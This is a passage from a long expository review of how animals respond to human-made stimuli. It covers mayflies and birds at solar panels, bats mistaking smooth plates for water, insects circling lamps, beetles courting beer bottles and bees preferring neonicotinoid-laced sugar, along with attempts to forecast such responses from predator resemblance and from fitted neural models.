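The glass-covered petals also attracted many more insects than the bare ones, so the bare petals attracted fewer because of their texture, not their material. The 2020 experiment used the same site but counted a different mayfly species, *Ephemera danica*, so it did not show whether the petal texture would deter the mayflies that had preferred porous glass.

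The petal result also shows a weakness in the rule. Under the evening sky, the petal surface reflected horizontally polarised light with a degree of about 40%, well above the 15% threshold, so by the rule mayflies should have taken it for water, at least from that direction. But none came in a pilot test where it was the only surface available. The smooth plastic, at about 95%, attracted many. Evidently, stronger polarisation attracts more mayflies even well above the threshold, so the rule is better at ranking surfaces than at predicting how many insects will come.

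### Working solar farms

Takács and colleagues flew a polarisation camera over a Hungarian solar farm from sunrise to sunset. The panels face south at a fixed tilt of 33°, so the angle of polarisation varies with the viewpoint. On a sunny day, up to 58% of the panel area met the conditions for water for an insect flying along the rows, with the peak soon after sunrise. For an insect flying across the rows, the peak was 29%, near noon.

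These figures predict when and from where insects should be most at risk, but nobody counted insects to check. The software also labelled parts of the sky and the rough grass as water. The researchers disregarded these areas because the insects look for water below them and ignore small, scattered patches. Even with a single cue, predicting the response requires knowing where the animal looks and how large a patch it needs.

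*Here comes the sun* (2021), a student project at a solar array in Ohio, found no dragonflies laying eggs on panels with white grids and suggested that the grids were the reason. But dragonflies may not have been attracted to the panels even without the grids. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues placed four metal trays beside rivers, pools and canals in western Mexico. Two were painted green and polarised about 80% of the light, and two had a steel base and polarised about 20%. One tray of each type held water.

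Most of the local dragonfly and damselfly species showed no interest in the trays. Of the four most common visitors, only one, a damselfly, showed any preference for the green trays, and the evidence for this was marginal. The team had also predicted that the polarising trays would attract more insects at an undisturbed site than near towns, where selection might already have favoured avoidance. They did not find this difference. Polarisation alone did not predict the insects' response. The trays were less than a metre long, so species that need larger ponds may have ignored them, and smell or water temperature may also matter.

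The effect on birds was more surprising. Dead loons and grebes, which live on water, were found at solar farms in the California desert, and these deaths led in 2014 to the "lake effect" hypothesis that birds mistake panels for lakes. Nobody knew at the time whether birds could detect polarised light reflected from the ground, so the deaths could not have been predicted from the optics of the panels.

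Diehl and colleagues later found that songbirds in New York State preferred feeders with shiny black bases. When they replaced a matte black base, which still polarised light strongly, with a more matte one that barely polarised it, visits to the remaining shiny black base rose. This suggests that polarisation mattered as well as colour. But birds showed no preference between polarising and non-polarising panels on the ground, and the study did not test loons or grebes.

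At two California solar farms, radar showed flying animals descending more often than over nearby land, but it could not reliably distinguish birds from insects and showed no clear evidence that they changed direction. Searchers found a few dead water birds at desert and grassland farms and none in the comparison areas. In irrigated farmland, they found similar numbers inside and outside the solar farm. Nobody saw a water bird try to land on a panel. The lake effect remains plausible for some species in dry places, but it is much less certain than the attraction of horseflies to panels.

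### Bats and smooth surfaces

Bats have a similar rule that uses sound. They find their way by calling and listening for echoes. Rough ground scatters some of each call back from many directions. A smooth pond reflects calls like a mirror, so those that strike it at a slant bounce away, and the only strong echo comes from straight below. Max Planck Society's *Ears tuned to water* explains that this was a reliable sign of water because nature has no other large, smooth surfaces.

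People have made many smooth surfaces that bats can mistake for water. Greif and Siemers (2010), in *Innate recognition of water bodies in echolocating bats*, released bats over smooth metal, plastic and wooden plates, and the bats tried to drink from them. They ignored plates with small ridges. All 15 species tested, from three families, responded to the smooth plates. Young bats that had never encountered a body of water did too, so they could not have learned the response from ponds. In a later field test, *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*, 11 species tried to drink from a sheet of clear plastic. When the areas of plastic and water were equal, the bats approached both about equally often.

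Greif and Siemers also found that bats kept treating the plates as water when their other senses gave conflicting information. Because the echo outweighs the other cues, the response is much easier to predict than in cases like the prey in the pond, where an observer has to know how the animal combines its cues, as is usual. Someone who knew the echo rule could test a new material with a loudspeaker and a microphone, without knowing how it looks or smells to a bat.

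The same geometry has a different effect when the surface is vertical. When a bat approaches a smooth wall at a slant, its calls bounce forward and away, so no echo returns from ahead and the wall resembles open air until the bat is very close. Greif and colleagues reported in 2017 that bats collide with smooth vertical surfaces. According to innovations-report's *Glass fronts can be acoustic illusions for bats*, greater mouse-eared bats and other species often detect smooth glass only at the last moment.

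A plate that a bat mistakes for water when the plate is lying flat can therefore be almost undetectable when the plate is upright. Researchers could have predicted the collisions by 2010, because the explanation for the drinking attempts already implied that a smooth wall would return no echo to a bat approaching at a slant. They could have predicted that bats would fail to detect the wall, but not how many crashes would follow, because that also depends on how fast the bat is flying and whether it hears an echo in time to turn.

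## Responses that surprised researchers: lamps, beer bottles and pesticides

The way bats recognise water already implied that they would fail to detect a smooth wall. Insects at lamps are a harder case, because people had watched the behaviour for two thousand years and still explained it wrongly. Researchers were also surprised to find beetles trying to mate with beer bottles and bees eating more of a food when it contained insecticide.

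### Four theories about insects at lamps

*Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that written records of people using light to trap insects go back to about 1 AD. People could predict from experience that moths would gather around a new lamp. They needed a theory only for less familiar questions, such as whether fewer would gather around a cooler lamp or one that pointed upward.

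Fabian and colleagues list four popular theories about why insects gather around lamps. Insects might fly toward a lamp to escape, as they would toward a gap in the foliage. They might mistake it for the moon and try to steer by it. The lamp's heat might attract them, or its brightness might blind them so that they fly erratically and cannot leave.

The moon theory is the most precise. The moon is so far away that an insect can fly straight by keeping it at a constant angle β from its direction of travel. A nearby lamp changes direction as the insect moves, so the same rule produces a curve. After the insect has gone round the lamp through an angle φ, in radians, its distance from the lamp is

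r = r₀ e^(−φ cot β)

where r₀ is the distance at the start. An insect that keeps the lamp 80° to one side ends each circuit about a third as far away as it began, and so spirals in. At 90° it circles, and at larger angles it spirals outward.

Testing these theories required three-dimensional records of small insects flying in near darkness, which were very hard to make until recently. Fabian and colleagues shot 477 short videos of insects from ten orders in Costa Rica. They also glued tiny frames, each with three reflective markers, to the backs of moths and dragonflies. Infrared cameras tracked the frames as the insects flew around a lamp in a tent 2 metres across, recording each insect's path and the direction of its tilt.

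The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp's direction, with their backs tilted toward it, and rarely flew straight at it. On a scale where 1 means the back tilts directly toward the lamp and −1 directly away, the four main species averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. One of them, the common darter dragonfly, averaged only 0.17 in darkness.

This tilt is a known reflex, the dorsal light response. The sky is normally the brightest thing an insect sees, even at night, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays upright. Near a lamp, the reflex tips it sideways. Its wings push in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, so part of their lift now pulls it toward the lamp and bends its path into a circle. For a level turn, the radius is

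r = v² / (g tan b)

where v is the insect's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is the sideways tilt. Common darters had a median tilt of 44° near the lamp, compared with 12° under diffuse light from above. At that tilt, an insect flying at 2 metres per second would circle with a radius of about 40 centimetres.

The same reflex explains two other patterns in the videos. An insect flying away from the lamp tips its back toward the light behind it, so it climbs steeply and stalls. One that passes over the lamp turns upside down and dives.

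### Testing the theories with new lighting

All four older theories were attempts to explain why insects gather at an ordinary lamp, so observing that gathering could not show which was right. The four theories and the tilting reflex each imply different behavior in less usual arrangements.

| Theory | Near a lamp | Lit sheet on the ground | Lit sheet overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | straight toward it | straight down | straight up |
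| Moon compass | circles or spirals, with the lamp always on the same side | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
| Heat | no effect if the lamp is cool | no effect if the lamp is cool | no effect if the lamp is cool |
| Blinding | no consistent pattern | no consistent pattern | no consistent pattern |
| Tilting reflex | circles, stalls and dives | turns over and crashes | normal flight |

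The insects behaved as the tilting reflex implies. They flipped and crashed over a lit sheet on the ground. When the experimenters stretched the sheet above them and lit it from below, the insects flew through the space underneath without gathering at the lamp. Their paths were typically 1.2 times as long as the straight line between start and finish, compared with 3.2 times near a bare lamp. LEDs trap many insects while giving off almost no infrared, which counts against the heat theory.

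To test the moon theory more directly, Fabian and colleagues switched off one lamp while an insect was circling it and switched on another nearby. An insect steering by a compass should keep the new lamp on the same side as the old one. In 25 of the 37 videos in which the insect began to circle the second lamp, it reversed direction, which put the new lamp on its other side. Most of these videos showed butterflies, which fly by day, but owlet moths also reversed in nine of their twelve videos.

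Not every insect responded this way. Three oleander hawkmoths flew level over the lamps, although lamps trap this species in the wild. Nobody knows why the results differ. Most small insects in a clear tank turned over when ultraviolet light came from below, but fruit flies did not. The other flies turned over above ultraviolet light but not above a white LED. A lighting designer who knew about the reflex but not the wavelengths that trigger it could still predict wrongly, much as the designers of filtered streetlights did for turtles.

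Other recent studies suggest that tilting is only part of the explanation. In *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina*, 45 of 133 male moths flew directly toward a lamp indoors. *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour* lists flight into the lamp among the five most common responses of wild moths, although the experimenters released them from pots that pointed at it. Neither study was designed to test the tilting reflex, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that insects rarely fly toward a light.

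It is also unclear how insects come close enough for a lamp to trap them. *Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* cites attraction distances of more than 20 metres for moths and more than 40 for mayflies and caddisflies. But Fabian and colleagues know of only one long-distance tracking experiment, and in it only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at the lamp. Distant light may instead affect how insects navigate. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* reports that moths headed for the darker part of the sky, and that moths in an indoor simulator changed direction when the experimenters moved the dark side.

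Before Fabian and colleagues measured free flight, an observer could reasonably have argued that insects would not crash over a lit sheet. Biologists had documented the dorsal light response in tethered insects long before 2024, which makes the crashes look foreseeable. But from the reflex alone, an observer would also expect insects to tilt toward a low moon and circle, which they do not do. Fabian and colleagues cannot yet explain this.

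### Beetles on beer bottles

In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, a behaviour they had come across by chance beside a road. The bottles, known in Australia as stubbies, were short and brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. The beetles have shiny brown wing cases covered in small pits, and Gwynne and Rentz suggested that light glinting off the bumps made the glass look like a very large female.

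Gwynne and Rentz then put four bottles on open ground where flying males could see them. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. In all, six males mounted bottles and stayed until somebody removed them. The mistake can be fatal, because ants attacked males that would not let go.

This small trial confirmed that the bottles attracted males, but it could not separate the effects of colour, size, shape and texture. Greggor and colleagues attribute the attraction to the bottles' colour and contours. They suggest that making bottles with different colours and textures could prevent it, a prediction researchers could test with a few painted bottles.

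The beetle's cues seem simple in hindsight, but nobody appears to have published experiments on them before 1983. Biologists did know, from work by Niko Tinbergen and colleagues in the 1940s, that male grayling butterflies chase paper dummies that barely resemble a female. An entomologist could have guessed from this that some male insect would court a piece of litter. To predict that this beetle would court this bottle, someone would have had to think of pairing the two.

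The response therefore could not have been predicted from what was in print, though it was not complicated. A person holding a female beetle beside a stubby beer bottle might well have noticed the resemblance. But people make millions of kinds of object, and there are about as many insect species, so nobody can check every pair. A more practical method would start from the cue. If a male looks for something large, brown and glossy on open ground, an observer could list the manufactured objects that fit that description. This only works if someone has already studied what the male looks for.

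### Bees that ate more of the treated food

Neonicotinoids are insecticides chemically similar to nicotine. Farmers often apply them to seeds, and the growing plant carries them into its nectar and pollen. When experiments suggested that low doses harm bees, critics replied that bees in the field might avoid treated crops and feed on other flowers.

*A dangerous habit* (Kessler, 2016) describes how a team at Newcastle University tested this idea. The team kept honeybees and buff-tailed bumblebees in dark cages for 24 hours and gave them a choice between plain sugar solution and sugar solution containing one of three neonicotinoids, at concentrations from 1 to 1,000 nanomolar. The bees did not avoid any of the three at the levels found in nectar. Unexpectedly, both species ate more of the solutions containing imidacloprid or thiamethoxam than of the plain solution, although these two insecticides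 reduced the total amount they ate.

The team also recorded from taste neurons in the bees' mouthparts. No neuron responded to the insecticides, and the sugar-detecting neurons responded to sugar as usual. An observer with only these recordings would have predicted that bees would eat equal amounts of both solutions. In *Bees Drawn to Pesticides*, Grens quotes Nigel Raine, a bee researcher outside the team, who found the result surprising for this reason.

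The preference might instead arise after the bee swallows the food, as it does in mice that learn to prefer sugar to sweetener through signals from the gut. Neonicotinoids activate the nicotinic acetylcholine receptors in an insect's nervous system, including those in brain regions that bees use for learning and memory. Newcastle University suggested at the time that the pesticides might act on bees as nicotine acts on people, making the food more rewarding.

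Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling*, looked for this route in honeybees. They offered caged bees five feeders, three of which contained thiamethoxam at 1, 5 or 10 nanomolar, about the range found in nectar. The bees favoured the treated food from the first day. Single bees given two solutions visited both about equally often, but fed longer on the treated one and took more sips of it. They apparently couldn't tell the solutions apart on arrival, but something made them keep feeding on the treated one.

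Bees eating treated food had more dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in their brains than bees eating plain sugar, but the difference was gone ten minutes after the meal. Bees that had lived on treated food were also more likely than others to extend their tongues when a drop of very dilute thiamethoxam touched their antennae. Applying a dopamine-blocking drug to the thorax reduced this response, but applying the solvent alone did not.

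The evidence that the effect works through dopamine is suggestive but incomplete. Li and colleagues call the link correlative because they measured dopamine in whole brains, and dopamine also affects movement, arousal and learning to avoid things. The tongue test is also puzzling. If bees cannot detect thiamethoxam, those that extended their tongues may have been responding to the drop of liquid, which would mean that exposure had made them more ready to feed in general.

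### Conflicting results from other bees

Other experiments disagree about whether bees prefer neonicotinoids and whether they can detect them.

In *Foraging bumblebees acquire a preference for neonicotinoid-treated food with prolonged exposure* (2018), Arce, Ramos Rodrigues and colleagues let ten colonies forage for ten days on sugar solution with 0, 2 or 11 parts per billion (ppb) of thiamethoxam. At first the bees drank less of the 2 ppb solution than of the plain one. By the last day, they drank 28% more of the 2 ppb solution and 26% more of the 11 ppb solution than of the plain one.

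The experimenters moved the feeders halfway through, and the bees still visited the treated ones more. Arce and colleagues conclude that bumblebees can somehow detect thiamethoxam. Their bees showed the preference differently from the honeybees in the 2026 experiment. They made more visits to treated feeders but did not feed for longer on each visit. If both results are right, one explanation may not cover both species.

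Parkinson, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Mouthparts of the bumblebee (Bombus terrestris) exhibit poor acuity for the detection*, searched further for a sense of taste that could explain this. They recorded from more parts of the mouth and used a sugar mixture that imitates rapeseed nectar. The recordings did not change at the neonicotinoid concentrations found in fields, and changed slightly only at 10,000 to 100,000 times those levels. In two-minute feeding tests, bumblebees rejected bitter quinine but drank even lethal neonicotinoid solutions. Taste through the mouthparts therefore does not seem to explain how the colonies found the treated feeders after the move.

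In *No evidence for neonicotinoid preferences in the bumblebee Bombus impatiens*, Muth, Gaxiola and Leonard (2020) tested 338 common eastern bumblebees with imidacloprid at three concentrations. The bees showed no preference after 24 hours. In a second experiment, the team paired treated and plain solutions with distinctive floral cues, so that the bees could learn to associate a cue with the insecticide's effects. The bees did not come to favour the cue paired with imidacloprid.

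| Study | Bees | Insecticide | Length | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | honeybees, buff-tailed bumblebees | imidacloprid, thiamethoxam | 24 hours | more of the treated food |
| Arce and colleagues | buff-tailed bumblebees | thiamethoxam | 10 days | more of the treated food, but only after several days |
| Muth and colleagues | common eastern bumblebees | imidacloprid | 24 hours | no preference in sugar solution |
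| Li and colleagues | honeybees | thiamethoxam | 10 days | more of the treated food from the first day |

Age may also matter. In the Newcastle experiments, newly emerged bumblebees avoided imidacloprid at 1 and 10 nanomolar, unlike the older foragers. Colonies can differ too. *Sublethal doses of insecticide reduce thermal tolerance of a stingless bee* reports that bees from two hives showed no preference between plain sugar and sugar with imidacloprid, while those from a third ate more of the plain sugar.

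Most of these experiments found that bees did not avoid treated nectar, contrary to the critics' suggestion. A prediction of indifference would have been right for common eastern bumblebees and wrong for honeybees offered thiamethoxam. Before 2015, the known facts about the receptors gave little help in predicting whether bees would be indifferent to treated nectar or prefer it. Those facts explained how neonicotinoids paralyse insects, and could equally have supported a prediction that bees would feel ill and stop eating.

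### Coloured leg bands on zebra finches

When experiments give conflicting results, the surprising effect may not exist. Researchers put coloured bands on birds' legs to tell them apart, and in the early 1980s Nancy Burley reported that female zebra finches preferred males with red bands to males with green ones. Later papers described effects of band colour on the birds' behaviour, physiology and breeding success. The preference also had a plausible mechanism, since male zebra finches have red beaks and red bands might appeal to an existing taste for that colour.

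In 2018 Daiping Wang, Wolfgang Forstmeier and colleagues reported eight experiments on 730 banded finches from four captive populations, more birds than in all 23 publications that clearly supported an effect of band colour. Band colour explained none of the variation in the birds' reproductive success. Just eight of 39 earlier publications had reported only null results, and the reported effects were closer to zero in studies with larger samples, which suggests that researchers had tended to publish positive findings.

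These experiments measured breeding success, so they do not directly rule out a brief preference in a choice test. They do show how easily a mechanism can make a doubtful result look credible, since a prediction of the effect based on beak colour would have seemed correct for 35 years.

The evidence that bees prefer thiamethoxam is stronger than this, because teams in Newcastle, London and Beijing each found the preference using different methods. The evidence that they prefer imidacloprid comes mainly from the 2015 experiments, which need to be repeated with the same species.

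### Wrong mechanism, unasked question, unexamined pathway

More research on the animal's senses would not have prevented all of these failures. People had the wrong mechanism for lamps, and measuring how insects tilt in flight was enough to show this. Nobody had asked about beer bottles, and even a complete account of the beetle's eye would not have led to a prediction about them unless someone did. The recordings from the bees' mouthparts seem to have been accurate, but the bees' preference probably comes from a pathway that acts after the food is swallowed, which the recordings did not cover. Researchers can guard against this last kind of failure by asking what else a new substance affects once it is inside the animal.

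## Forecasts from resemblance and from fitted models of the nervous system

Researchers who recorded from bees' mouthparts knew which cells they were measuring, but biologists often have to forecast responses with much less information. When foxes reach an island, nobody has time to map the brain of every small mammal there, but a conservationist can ask how closely a fox resembles something the animals already fear. Where recordings of the animals' behaviour or nerve activity exist, a modeller can fit a network to them and run it on the new stimulus. Each method leaves out some of the steps between the object and the animal's response, and its errors tend to come from those steps.

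### What past danger implies about new predators

Signal detection theory makes the idea of resemblance precise. Andrew Sih, Pete Trimmer, Sean Ehlman and their co-workers assume that after a sudden change, animals keep using the threshold that served their ancestors. An animal then treats a new thing as dangerous if

L(x) > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / E)

L(x) is the likelihood of the signal x under danger divided by its likelihood under safety. As before, p is the past probability of danger, F is the loss from a false alarm, and E is the gain from a justified escape.

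Suppose missing a danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so F/E is 1/20. If danger was present 10% of the time, the threshold is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, so the animal flees even when something safe is about twice as likely as a predator to produce the signal. If danger was present only 0.1% of the time, the threshold is 999 × 1/20, or about 50, so the animal flees only if a predator is at least 50 times as likely as something safe to produce the signal.

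To turn these thresholds into forecasts, we need a scale for the signals. With the earlier bell curves, centred on 0 for safe things and 2 for dangerous ones, L(x) = e^(2x − 2) and the two thresholds are at signals of 0.60 and 2.96. The table shows how often prey would flee from a newcomer.

| Newcomer's average signal | Prey from the dangerous place | Prey from the safe place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (just like a familiar predator) | 92% | 17% |
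| 1 (halfway) | 66% | 3% |
| 0 (just like something safe) | 27% | 0.2% |

Prey from the safe place would usually ignore even a predator identical to those their ancestors knew. Tame island animals may therefore detect a new predator's resemblance to those predators and still not respond, so their tameness does not show that they fail to recognise it.

Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, found that prey can be more vulnerable to a new predator if they could easily tell safe things from dangerous ones in the past. When the two kinds of signal are far apart, the best threshold lies well away from both, and a moderately unusual predator falls on the safe side of it. If familiar predators gave an average signal of 4 instead of 2, the formula would put the threshold for prey from the dangerous place at 1.80 instead of 0.60. A newcomer with an average signal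 of 1 would then frighten them 21% of the time instead of 66%.

The formula treats each alarm as a single decision. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, simulated animals that face the same decision repeatedly while they store energy for breeding. Fleeing uses up reserves, and the animal has to replace them later, when a predator is just as likely to be nearby. For an animal with middling reserves, the single-decision formula lowers the threshold signal for fleeing from 0.67 to 0.26 when the chance of danger rises from 10% to 20%. In the simulation the threshold rises, so the animals become bolder as danger increases.

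When the simulation also included a fixed risk of death from causes such as disease, prey were most easily frightened at intermediate levels of danger. Where predators were very rare or very common, only a strong signal made them flee. The simulation therefore still predicts that prey from very safe places will ignore new predators, but it no longer predicts that the most heavily hunted prey will be the most wary. Cichlid fish provide some evidence for this, as they reacted less intensely to alarm odours if they had previously lived with a high background risk. The result also depends on how long danger lasts, because an animal that expects a predator to leave soon can hide and wait.

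### Tests on introduced predators

Carthey and Blumstein (2018) argue that the evolutionary experience of prey can predict their responses to all predators, native or introduced. Australia is a good place to test this. Its native mammalian predators, such as quolls and Tasmanian devils, are marsupials, which diverged from placental mammals about 160 million years ago. Dingoes, which are placental, arrived about 4,000 years ago, and people brought domestic dogs, cats and foxes about 150 years ago.

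In *Novel predators emit novel cues*, Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017) measured the resemblance between predators' odours chemically instead of inferring it from ancestry. They compared about 900 airborne compounds from the urine, droppings and used bedding of placental and marsupial predators. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 complete separation, placentals and marsupials scored 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for bedding. Dogs and dingoes were the only pair of species whose odours matched in all three.

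If prey rely on resemblance, animals that have long lived with dingoes should recognise dogs but not cats. Earlier experiments had suggested that mainland bandicoots and bush rats do this. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016) report in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* that island bandicoots, unlike mainland ones, are naive to dogs. Rabbits in Australia also fit the pattern, as they responded to the odour of foxes, which their European ancestors knew, but not to that of quolls.

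This evidence is weaker than it looks. The behavioural results came before the chemical comparison, so the odours explain them in retrospect. Carthey and colleagues also cite experiments in which bush rats did not avoid dog droppings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that bush rats recognise dogs.

Larger comparisons have counted against forecasting from resemblance, at least for small mammals. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2023) combined 134 experiments on how 36 species react to the scent of medium-sized predators. The animals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. Wariness did not depend on how much an introduced predator differed from the nearest native one in ancestry or way of life, or on how many generations had passed since it arrived. Wariness did vary with the predator's body mass relative to the prey's.

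*Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* describes field experiments in the deserts of Australia, North America and Israel. The experimenters used giving-up density, the amount of food an animal leaves in a patch, as one measure of fear. Small mammals became more vigilant at the scent of foxes in all three regions, including Australia, the only one where foxes are not native.

*Antipredator Responses by Native Mosquitofish to Non-Native Cichlids* compares mosquitofish's reactions to two introduced predators, the Mayan cichlid and the African jewelfish. The results went against predictions the researchers had stated in advance. Mosquitofish responded more strongly to the jewelfish, and populations that had lived with jewelfish responded no differently from those that had not. The suggested explanations are that jewelfish resemble native predators closely enough to trigger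 a response, that mosquitofish use general signs of danger, or that they fear anything new. Any of these would fit the results, so the experiment does not show which is correct.

Resemblance still seems to matter in some settings. Freshwater and marine prey are more often naive to introduced predators than land prey are, and naivety is greatest where the predator has no native relative in the same genus. An observer who knows only how the species are related should therefore be more confident in a forecast for a lake than in one for a desert.

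### Resemblance as the animal perceives it

Failed forecasts like these do not refute detection theory, because the theory concerns resemblance in the signal the animal uses to decide. Ancestry is a rough substitute for that signal, and a chemical profile is only somewhat better. Carthey and colleagues chose an instrument about as sensitive to such compounds as a mammal's nose, but they compared the groups on every compound it detected. No single compound accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups. Prey may respond to only a few of the compounds, or to their proportions.

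One candidate is 2-phenylethylamine, which is abundant in the urine of several placental carnivores. It binds to an odour receptor in rats and mice and makes them avoid the source even if they have never encountered a predator. If the urine of a marsupial such as the quoll also contained it, a rat might treat quoll and cat as equally dangerous even though nearly everything else in the two odours differed. As of 2017, nobody had published measurements of the compound in marsupials. No single compound has frightened every prey species tested, so testing for one compound would not predict how every species responds.

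The forecast also depends on the source of the odour. Cat and dingo urine clearly differed in odour, but the odours of their bedding did not differ significantly. Prey that know dingoes might therefore recognise a cat from its body odour but not from its urine. However, there were only three to nine samples per species for each type of odour, so a real difference in the bedding could easily have gone undetected.

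People can also judge resemblance by the wrong sense. Greggor and colleagues explain that turtles and seabirds swallow plastic because it resembles prey in colour, shape and movement. Elmer, Madliger and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting common senses*, note that plastic at sea also gives off dimethyl sulphide, an odour that the prey of many seabirds release. Changing the colour of a plastic bag might therefore leave its main attraction to a seabird untouched. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, extend the theory slightly to cover cases like this, where a bird can approach, avoid or ignore a piece of plastic.

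Some animals group things that share no obvious cue. In an example from Greggor and colleagues, an animal might put garbage bins and children in one category because both drop food. An observer could not discover that likeness by measuring bins and children, and would have to know what the animal had learned.

Researchers studying bird collisions with aircraft have measured resemblance and visibility as the birds perceive them. They recorded the properties of the brown-headed cowbird's eye, built a model of its colour vision and used the model to choose wavelengths that should stimulate its photoreceptors strongly. Elmer and colleagues also tested whether birds avoid the chosen lights. This test is necessary because a model of the eye predicts only the eye's output, which was a poor guide to how green turtles respond to yellow light.

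### Networks that listened to frog calls

A fitted model can cover the later steps without describing each one. Male túngara frogs of Central America attract females with a falling note called a whine, to which they can add short notes called chucks. Chakraborty, Mangiamele and Burmeister (2010), in *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation*, explain that a whine is enough for a female to recognise her species, although females greatly prefer a whine with chucks. *Development of Communication Behaviour* cites experiments by Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand in which females of a related species, whose males produce no chucks, preferred their own males' call with túngara chucks added. Watching those females with their own males would not have revealed the preference.

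In 1998 Steven Phelps and Ryan tried to predict such responses with small artificial neural networks. Each network received a call as a series of brief slices that gave the strength of the sound at different frequencies. Phelps and Ryan kept the networks that best distinguished the túngara call from noise, altered them at random and repeated the process over many generations. They then tested the networks on calls not used in this selection, including calls of related species and reconstructed calls of extinct ancestors. The strength of the networks' responses closely tracked how readily real females approached the same sounds.

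The networks produced these forecasts of behaviour without any data on what females prefer. The researchers had already measured most of the females' responses, so by the strict definition the match was a retrodiction, although a demanding one.

A later experiment came closer to a true prediction. Phelps and Ryan trained networks on different sequences of calls before training them on the modern túngara call. Some first learned a sequence of reconstructed ancestral calls, while others learned sequences that did not follow the frogs' ancestry. All the networks learned to recognise the modern call, but those trained on the ancestral sequence best predicted females' responses to other calls. These networks were also biased toward calls that resembled ancestral ones. In 2001 Phelps, Ryan and Rand reported that they had looked for the same bias in real females and found it. The prediction depended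 on reconstructed ancestral calls, which no one has heard.

In a more direct kind of fitting, Meckenhäuser, Hennig and Nawrot (2011), in *Modeling phonotaxis in female Gryllus bimaculatus with artificial neural networks*, trained networks with as few as three hidden units to predict, from features such as the length of a song's pulses and pauses, how attractive female crickets find it. *Critical Song Features for Auditory Pattern Recognition in Crickets* reports a larger version, in which networks learned from some behavioural experiments and predicted the results of the others.

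The test songs in the cricket work varied the same few features as the training songs. Good predictions for them show that the network can predict responses to songs that fall between known ones. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so for sounds with a feature the experimenters never varied, such as a second singer or road noise.

### Images designed for chosen neurons

Researchers have tested models of the visual cortex more severely by using them to create stimuli unlike anything in the training data. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from 107 sites in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system that responds to fairly complex shapes. They added a layer to a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and fitted that layer to predict each site's firing rate from the network's internal activity. For naturalistic images not used in the fitting,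 the model accounted for 89% of the variation in firing that the image could explain.

Bashivan and colleagues then used the model to design images. Starting from a random image, a program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the firing rate that the model predicted for one site. The resulting images looked like swirling abstract textures. At about two-thirds of the sites tested, they drove firing above the highest level that any naturalistic image had produced, and the typical gain was 39%. The researchers had partial success with the harder task of exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet.

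The model accounted for a little over half of the explainable variation in responses to the synthetic images, much less than for the naturalistic ones. It was good at indicating which way to change an image, but less accurate at predicting exactly how a neuron would respond. This was enough to control the neurons' responses, because the researchers could show several candidate images and keep the best.

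In the same year Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues used a similar method in mice. They used their model to design an image for each of many neurons in the primary visual cortex, and these images excited the neurons more than control images did. The fitted model captured something that the verbal description of the mechanism had missed, since many of the images contained corners and checkerboard patterns instead of the simple striped patches that textbook accounts of this area would suggest.

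Eric Wang, Tolias and colleagues published a more general model of mouse visual cortex in 2025. They trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, then adapted it to new mice with much less data. The model also received each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed to account for some changes in the animal's state. Although trained only on natural video, it predicted responses to several unfamiliar kinds of stimulus, including drifting noise patterns and fields of moving dots, and did so more accurately than models fitted to a single mouse.

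A 2023 competition gives a rough idea of how much such a change of stimulus can reduce accuracy. Entrants predicted the activity of thousands of mouse neurons from video. The winning model's correlation with individual recordings was about 0.29 for natural videos and 0.22 for other kinds of stimulus, a loss of about a quarter. Both figures are low partly because a neuron rarely responds to the same video in the same way twice.

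All these models predict the responses of neurons, not behaviour. A monkey in the V4 experiment only had to look at a screen, and we cannot tell from the recordings whether it would approach, avoid or ignore an object that looked like one of the synthetic images.

### A fly brain simulated from its wiring

The fruit fly is the first animal with a complex brain for which researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the adult. In 2024 Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues turned it into a working simulation, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, given here in slightly simplified form:

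τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + I

The neuron's voltage v drifts back toward its resting value v₀ at a speed set by τ, while input I from other neurons pushes it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The model needed almost no fitting because the strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, with a positive or negative sign that depends on the neurotransmitter.

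When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The simulation identified intermediate neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. It predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis when activated with light. The simulation also predicted that one class of taste neuron, whose role was unclear, would weaken the response to sugar, as it did in real flies. About nine in ten of the predictions the team checked agreed with experiments.

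A score like this can overstate predictive skill. If most of the neurons in a test have no effect on feeding, always answering "no effect" will also be right most of the time. The predictions about particular neurons that do trigger feeding and the prediction about how different tastes combine are better evidence of skill.

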